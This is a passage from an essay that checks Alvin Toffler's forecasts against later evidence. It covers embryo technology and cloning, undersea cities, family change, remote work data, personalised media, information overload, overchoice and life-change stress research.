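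Toffler's confidence was a poor guide to his accuracy throughout these forecasts. He called serial marriage inevitable, but it remained a minority pattern. He wrote only that gay parenthood "may" come, and the law in much of the West now recognizes it.

### Dated claims about bodies and babies

The chapter on science contains some of the book's wildest material. Much of it is quoted, and several of the firmest dates come from the scientists Toffler quotes.

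| Forecast | Source and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned human being | The geneticist Joshua Lederberg: within fifteen years, so by about 1985 | Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996; no confirmed human clone |
| Frozen embryos for sale, with sex, colouring, size and IQ foretold | The biologist E. S. E. Hafez: in ten to fifteen years | First IVF birth in 1978; first birth from a frozen embryo in 1984; commercial IQ and height scores for embryos by 2025 |
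| Babies without pregnancy | Toffler: "only a matter of years" | Premature lambs survived up to four weeks in an artificial womb in 2017; no human birth |
| Redesigned human bodies | Toffler: "within a reasonably short period" | First gene-edited babies in 2018 |
| Commonplace artificial tissues and organs | The bioengineer R. M. Kenedi: perhaps by 1984 | Pacemakers, heart valves and hips are routine; permanent artificial hearts and livers are not |
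| Human thoughts fed straight into a computer | A RAND Corporation panel: median guess 2020 | Paralysed volunteers have moved cursors through brain implants since 2004 |

Toffler cited the first human heart transplant as proof that even experts underestimate the speed of change. In January 1967 Dr Richard Cleveland told transplant specialists that it would come within five years, and Christiaan Barnard performed it that December. But Lederberg, Hafez and Kenedi all expected change to come sooner than it did. Most early heart transplant patients died quickly, so surgeons largely gave up the operation until better anti-rejection drugs arrived around 1980.

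The less spectacular forecasts were the most accurate. The Swedish biochemist Arne Tiselius told Toffler that the great future of industry would come from biology, and by 1982 human insulin made by bacteria was on sale. Toffler himself forecast sensors in the body and electrical stimulators to relieve pain, and both are now in use. He also expected a shortage of donor organs to drive surgeons towards plastic and electronic parts. Surgeons are now trying pig organs as well. In 2025 an American, Tim Andrews, lived for 271 days with a kidney from a gene-edited pig before doctors had to remove it, and formal trials of such kidneys began the same year.

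Editing embryos and editing a patient's own cells have become very different undertakings. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court sent him to prison. Most countries that regulate embryo editing forbid clinics to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. When doctors edit a patient's own cells, the patient's children do not inherit the change. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing drug designed for his particular mutation. The biophysicist Robert Sinsheimer, whom Toffler quotes, had promised both sons eight feet tall and broadly similar genetic therapy for inherited disease.

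Toffler wrote that some of these developments would fail, but that this was "unimportant" because others, perhaps more unsettling, would take their place. This made the chapter as a whole impossible to refute, though its individual claims can be tested.

### Hafez's frozen embryo

Hafez predicted that a woman would buy a frozen embryo, take it to her doctor and give birth to it, and that the seller would guarantee it free of genetic defects. The claim was specific enough to be proved wrong. Its direction was right, since fertility clinics now routinely freeze and transfer embryos.

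Whether the forecast came true on time depends on where one starts counting. In his notes, Toffler traced the claim to *Life* magazine in the autumn of 1965, so the fifteen years ran out in 1980, four years before the first birth from a frozen embryo. Counting from 1970 moves the deadline to 1985, which would make the forecast correct. Buying a ready-made embryo remains uncommon. IVF of every kind accounted for about 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, and few of those parents had bought one. Companies now sell forecasts of an embryo's IQ and height, but Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that picking the best-scoring of ten embryos would gain a couple about 2.5 IQ points on average. Newer scores may do somewhat better, but none can guarantee a result.

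Toffler was mostly wrong about why people would use IVF. He presented the embryo as something to shop for, but the people who paid for IVF were mainly couples who could not otherwise conceive. The prediction itself came from Hafez, who had described it to a mass-circulation magazine five years earlier.

In 1993, Toffler was still warning of "governments capable of practical eugenics", in a remark to *Wired* recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. Instead, private companies have sold embryo selection to parents.

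### Cities under the sea

The same chapter describes the undersea cities that obituary writers often mentioned. F. N. Spiess of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography had said in 1966 that within fifty years people would use the sea for food, minerals, transport and, as populations grew, living space. Toffler added work cities, medical cities and play cities on the sea bed, with hotels. Luu scores this as a failed forecast of colonisation before 2000, which is slightly harsh, because Toffler predicted only the "first wave" of the invasion of the sea by then and gave no date for the cities, which would come later.

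Much of the rest of Spiess's list came true, but without people living on the sea floor. Oil companies drill in very deep water, and fish farms now produce more than half the world's aquatic animals by the UN's count. Toffler was impressed by a General Electric scientist who had kept a hamster alive under water in a box made of artificial gill, but living there poses problems besides breathing. Divers who live at depth need days of decompression before they can come home, and everything they use has to withstand pressure and salt. Robots and crews based on ships do the work for less. Couples who wanted a child and couldn't have one kept IVF going through its bad early years, despite great expense and repeated failure, but undersea housing had no comparable group of customers.

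### What changed the family

Toffler called birth technology the "most obviously upsetting force" that families would face in the coming decades. He warned that anyone who discussed only the contraceptive pill was overlooking what biologists were developing.

The dates count against Toffler's forecast that reproductive technology would drive family change. At 1957 rates, an American woman would have had nearly 3.8 children. By 1976 that figure had fallen to 1.7, two years before the first IVF baby was born. Most of the rise in divorce had also happened by then. IVF accounts for one birth in forty, too few to explain why married couples are no longer a majority of households.

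Contraception is a stronger candidate, though economists argue about how much to credit the pill. American states gave young unmarried women legal access to it at different times around 1970, so researchers can compare them. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Power of the Pill* (2002), found that women with earlier access married later and entered professions such as law and medicine in greater numbers. Caitlin Myers, in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), separated pill laws from abortion laws and found that legal abortion had a large effect on early marriage and motherhood, while access to the pill had little. The effect of women's employment is even harder to isolate. The share of American women in the labour force rose from 43 per cent in 1970 to 60 per cent in 1999, but working could be either a cause or a result of having fewer children.

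Divorce law probably mattered less than it seems. California's no-fault law took effect in January 1970, six months before *Future Shock* appeared, and other states followed. Justin Wolfers, in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?* (2006), found that such laws produced a sharp rise in divorce that faded within about a decade. Law was decisive for gay parents, however, because without legal recognition a second mother or father might have no legal relationship to the child.

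Reproductive technology has most clearly affected some of these families. Donor sperm, IVF and surrogacy let gay couples and single women have genetic children, and IVF gives some women in their late thirties and forties a child they would not otherwise have had. But many children of same-sex couples were born in earlier relationships or adopted.

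## Remote work, personalised media and information overload

In *Future Shock*, Toffler expected technology to pull families apart. Ten years later, in *The Third Wave*, he thought it might bring them back together, because husbands, wives and perhaps children could work side by side at home. He called a home equipped for paid work by computer and telecommunications an "electronic cottage". He told readers who found the idea absurd that three hundred years earlier only a madman would have expected peasants to leave the fields for factories.

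### Commuting against communicating

Toffler expected remote work to eventually become cheaper than commuting, because fuel, parking and roads were getting more expensive while computers and telephone links were getting cheaper. He took his figures from Jack Nilles, an engineer at the University of Southern California who had coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973. Nilles's team studied 2,048 employees of a Los Angeles insurance company, who travelled an average of 21.4 miles a day to work and back. At 22 cents a mile, their travel cost $2.73 million a year. The team calculated that commuting by car used at least 29 times as much energy as telecommuting, while commuting by full bus or train used only twice as much.

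Toffler claimed more than these results supported. Nilles had assumed that people would work in small neighbourhood offices, not at home. Toffler acknowledged this before extending the argument to homes. He also wrote that the company could have hired nearly 300 more secretaries with the money, but the workers themselves paid most of it. Nilles estimated the company's share at $520 a year in extra pay for each downtown worker, or about $1.1 million in total. At the salary Toffler assumed, that would have paid for little more than a hundred secretaries.

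Managers at a Hewlett-Packard plant told Toffler that a third to a half of their staff could already work at home, given the equipment, but his own forecast was more cautious. He wrote that "if as few as 10 to 20 percent of the work force" moved home over the next 20 to 30 years (a period ending between 2000 and 2010), the economy, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition. He called this a possibility, or perhaps a plausibility.

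### How many people work at home

The share of Americans working at home was still far below the threshold when the period ended. Census figures show that 2.3 per cent of American workers mainly worked at home in 1980, after a long decline in the number of farmers and of doctors who practised at home. The share was 4.3 per cent in 2010 and 5.7 per cent in 2019. It then tripled to 17.9 per cent in 2021, according to Transportational's *Telework Rates Have Stabilized at Twice Pre-Pandemic Levels*, which draws on a Government Accountability Office report. *The Great Shift to Remote Work Has Hit a New Normal* (Fox, 2025) gives 13.3 per cent for 2024.

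The Census question covers only how people usually get to work, as New Geography explains, so it misses most people who work at home one or two days a week. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis instead measure the share of full working days spent at home, which was 26.9 per cent in March 2026, according to *Work from Home Rate* (2026) from FRED, the St Louis Federal Reserve's data service. The government's time-use survey counts anyone who did some work at home on a day they worked, even an hour of email. The survey's figure was 24 per cent for 2019, according to Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026), and 35 per cent for 2025, according to HCAMag's *How many workers are still working from home?*

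| Measure (United States) | 2019 | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who mainly work at home | 5.7% | 17.9% (2021) | 13.3% (2024) |
| Full paid days worked at home | about 7% | about 60% (May 2020) | 26.9% (March 2026) |
| People who did some work at home on a day they worked | 24% | about 42% (2020) | 35% (2025) |

Toffler's forecast concerned people who moved their jobs home, and the share who work entirely from home is now just within his range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status, usual full- or part-time status* shows that 10.5 per cent of people at work in 2025 teleworked for all their hours. Among full-time employees, 11.1 per cent were fully remote in May 2026, according to FRED's *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). A companion FRED series shows that 64.5 per cent worked fully on site in February, which leaves about a quarter who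 split their week between home and the workplace. Toffler had predicted that many people would work at home part-time.

The range was therefore right, but the date was at least ten years too early, and costs did not cause the change. The inflation-adjusted price of American petrol roughly halved between 1981 and 1998. Communication became so cheap that this hardly mattered, and by 2010 most American homes had broadband, yet very few people had stopped commuting. The obstacles were closer to the objections Toffler had listed and set aside, such as bosses who want to see their staff. Nilles later recalled that the insurance company's trial had gone well, but that managers dropped it because they feared unions would organise the small offices one by one.

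In 2020 the pandemic forced employers to try remote work all at once. WFH Research's *Updates December 2025* (2025) equates the lasting increase with almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace, so without the pandemic remote work might not have reached its present level until the late 2050s. In *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021), Barrero, Bloom and Davis argued that remote work would last because it had gone better than people expected, they had already paid for the equipment, and the stigma had faded. Toffler was right about what the technology would make possible, as the same lockdowns in 1980 would have stopped most office work.

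Toffler was half right about who would work from home. He thought typists and data-entry clerks could make the move most easily, followed by researchers and others who need time alone. Axios reports that 57 per cent of workers with an advanced degree did some work at home in 2025, compared with 30 per cent of those with some college education or a two-year degree. Much of the typists' work had disappeared by then, as Toffler had also forecast.

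### Cities and families after 2020

Toffler expected the consequences to be enormous, but so far they have been moderate. The largest effect has been on offices. Toffler imagined office towers standing "half empty" within his readers' lifetimes. About a fifth of American office space was vacant in 2025, and Kastle Systems, which runs door-entry systems, recorded attendance in ten large cities at a little over half its pre-pandemic level. But Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom found in *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities* (2021) that people who left the centres of big cities mostly moved to the suburbs of the same cities. The saving in fuel did not appear in the national total either, since Americans drove slightly more miles in 2024 than in 2019.

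He also hoped that people who could change jobs without moving home would join more churches, clubs and local campaigns. The Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, found that 30 per cent of Americans volunteered through an organisation in 2019, 23 per cent in 2021 and 28 per cent in 2023. The pandemic explains the drop, but by 2023 the rate had still not risen above its 2019 level.

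Toffler suspected that couples who worked together divorced less, and concluded that working at home would strengthen marriages. But his reasoning doesn't apply to couples who work at home for different employers, because they aren't working together. *Time Savings When Working from Home* (Aksoy et al., 2023) found that people in 27 countries saved an average of 72 minutes on each day they worked at home. They gave about 40 per cent of that time to their jobs and 11 per cent to looking after children or other people. This helps parents, but it is a much smaller change than the one Toffler described.

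### Demassification and the personal newspaper

Toffler began his case for demassification, the break-up of mass markets and mass media, with factories. On an old production line, switching products takes new tools and time, so identical goods are cheapest to make. When a computer controls the machines, switching may need only a different program, and varied goods cost little more than identical ones. He thought that cheap printing presses, cable television and video recorders would also make variety affordable in publishing and broadcasting, because each allowed a producer to survive on a smaller audience. He expected people's opinions to become more varied as a result.

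Toffler had some early evidence. The share of Americans who read a newspaper every day fell from 69 per cent in 1972 to 62 per cent in 1977, and a former president of NBC predicted that the three big television networks would have only half the prime-time audience by the late 1980s. The networks still had more than 60 per cent then, and fell below half some years later.

The break-up has since gone much further. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, found that streaming took 44.8 per cent of American television viewing in May 2025, against 24.1 per cent for cable and 20.1 per cent for broadcast channels, the first month in which it exceeded the other two combined. Cable, which Toffler expected to divide the mass audience, is now losing viewers. Daily newspapers sold about 62 million copies a day in 1978 and, by Pew's estimate, about 21 million in 2022. The Reuters Institute's *Digital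 News Report 2025* found that 54 per cent of Americans got news from social media and video platforms in a given week, more than from television or news sites. Some mass audiences survive, mainly for live sport. The Super Bowl of February 2025 drew nearly 128 million American viewers, a record at the time.

Toffler's best media forecast came earlier, in *Future Shock*. He described a proposal by Joseph Naughton, a computer specialist at the University of Pittsburgh, for a central computer that would store each person's occupation and interests, scan newspapers, films and tapes for matching items, and send them to the living room. Toffler wrote that it would lead to a newspaper "offering no two viewer-readers the same content". Facebook and TikTok work in much this way, except that their feeds rely mostly on what people watch and for how long, rather than on a stored profile of their interests.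 The companies also earn more from advertising when people stay longer.

Few companies deliver today's personalised media. Toffler claimed in 1970 that technology was "de-monopolizing communications without a shot being fired", but the Los Angeles Times found demassification hard to reconcile with a world of technology giants. Both observations are accurate, because what people watch can become more varied while fewer companies deliver it. Almost anyone can now publish a video, but viewers go where the most videos are and makers go where the most viewers are, so a platform that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Toffler expected nobody to replace the networks after they fell, but in Nielsen's figures for May 2025, YouTube and Netflix together had 20 per cent of viewing, almost exactly as much as all the broadcast channels.

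### Information overload

More channels also meant more to take in. Toffler popularised the phrase "information overload" but did not invent it. Many writers credit Bertram Gross, an American political scientist who discussed the problem in *The Managing of Organizations* (1964). James G. Miller, director of a mental health institute at the University of Michigan, had already studied it in "Information Input Overload and Psychopathology" (1960). Toffler's chapter draws on Miller and quotes Gross only on the value of routine. Toffler wrote that he coined the term "future shock" in 1965, but Gioia reports that the educators Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman had used it in a talk two years earlier.

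Toffler's argument about information overload starts from laboratory work that treated a person as a channel with limited capacity. He asks readers to imagine a factory worker who presses a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, the worker starts to miss blocks. If he must wait for a yellow block, two reds and a green, and then choose among several buttons, he fails at a much lower speed. Experiments of this kind showed that people slow down as the number of choices grows, and that beyond some speed their accuracy collapses.

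Toffler also linked overload to mental illness. Miller had found that healthy people who did word-association tests under time pressure gave answers more like those of patients with schizophrenia. But similar mistakes can have different causes, and Miller presented the connection as speculation.

A modest version of Toffler's claim about information overload has held up. In *Dealing with Information Overload* (2023), Miriam Arnold and colleagues reviewed 87 studies, field reports and conceptual papers on preventing or reducing overload at work, which they treat as a real problem that digital technology is making worse. The remedies include training people to manage their email and setting team rules about who needs to receive what, but the evidence for them is mixed.

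*Future Shock* describes a more ambitious remedy called OLIVER, a personal computer program that the computer pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor had written about in 1968. It would remember friends' favourite drinks, order flowers for a wife's birthday, pay the rent and eventually learn its owner's values well enough to attend meetings for him. AI assistants in 2026 can do most of these errands and answer far more questions than OLIVER's designers hoped. But people still have to check the assistants' work, and they also make it easy to produce more text for everyone else to read.

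### Overchoice

Toffler thought choice itself could become a burden, which he called "overchoice". Between 1950 and 1963 the number of soaps and detergents on American grocery shelves rose from 65 to 200, and one expert counted 25 million possible versions of a single sports car. The best-known later support came from a study published in 2000, in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery. Thirty per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24.

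Other researchers often failed to find the effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues explained much of the variation by showing that large selections cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, or people don't know what they want. Toffler was therefore right about buying an unfamiliar car but probably wrong about buying soap, since most shoppers already know which soap they like.

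### Is future shock an illness?

Toffler called future shock "a real sickness" and attributed it to overloading the body's adaptive systems and the mind's ability to make decisions. His main medical evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who asked thousands of people how much adjustment various events required. The death of a spouse scored 100 points, moving house 20 and a holiday 13. A person's total for the past year measured how much their life had changed, for better or worse.

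Rahe and Ransom Arthur then tested the scale on about 3,000 sailors on three American cruisers. The men reported the previous year's life changes before sailing, and the researchers checked the ships' medical records after six months at sea. The 10% of men who reported the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% who reported the least. The design was good for its time because the men reported their changes before they fell ill.

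The effect was much weaker than a comparison of the top and bottom tenths suggests, because that comparison hides how much the men within each group differed. In 1970, Rahe and his colleagues reported a correlation of 0.118 between life change and illness. Squaring that figure shows that life change could account for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in illness. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the field in *Science* in 1976 and concluded that life events explained at most about 9 per cent of the variation. The questionnaire also asked about changes in sleeping and eating, which can be early symptoms of illness rather than causes.

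A second problem is more serious for Toffler, because his theory requires change itself to be harmful. In 1975, Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer separated good events from bad ones and found that only the bad ones were associated with distress. Sheldon Cohen and colleagues later exposed 276 healthy volunteers to a cold virus. They reported in 1998 that people with troubles lasting a month or more, such as unemployment or family conflict, were more likely to develop colds, while those with brief stressful events were not. Someone who has been out of work for a year is suffering from a situation that has not changed.

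The research that Toffler publicised helped to establish that stress affects physical health, which doctors now accept, but it does not support the idea of a disease of change. Americans also move house and divorce less often than they did in the 1970s, so many would now score lower on the scale's items for those two events.

### Arrival, opposite or adaptation

Colvin (2017) argues in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now* that future shock has arrived and may be the strongest social force in the world. He cites an international survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 53 per cent of people said business and industry were changing too fast. Many feared losing their jobs to automation or because they lacked skills. These worries are reasonable, but a single survey cannot show that more people felt this way than in 1970, and fear of unemployment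 is not the illness Toffler described.

Gioia, who writes about music and culture, thinks that technology numbs people instead of shocking them. He says feeds deliver the same things every day and film studios repeat old stories with ageing stars, resulting in "information underload". His view is closer to Toffler's than he suggests. Toffler's list of symptoms ends in apathy and withdrawal, and one of his examples is a soldier in a British-led force in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire. The two writers describe a similar condition, but Toffler blames too much novelty and Gioia too little. Gioia is persuasive about repetitive feeds, but he offers no evidence that sameness causes the rise in depression he describes.

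Kevin Allison of GZERO Media offers two readings of *Future Shock*. In one, Toffler underestimated people's ability to adapt, and the world "didn't fall apart after 1970". In the other, the book was early, and smartphones and artificial intelligence are only now producing the overload it described. The first reading is better supported, because the breakdown Toffler feared did not come even though society never adopted the safeguard he proposed, public bodies with the power to delay or ban new technologies. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but it could only advise, and it closed in 1995. The second reading could still prove right, but it gives no date or measurable symptom that would allow anyone to show it was wrong.
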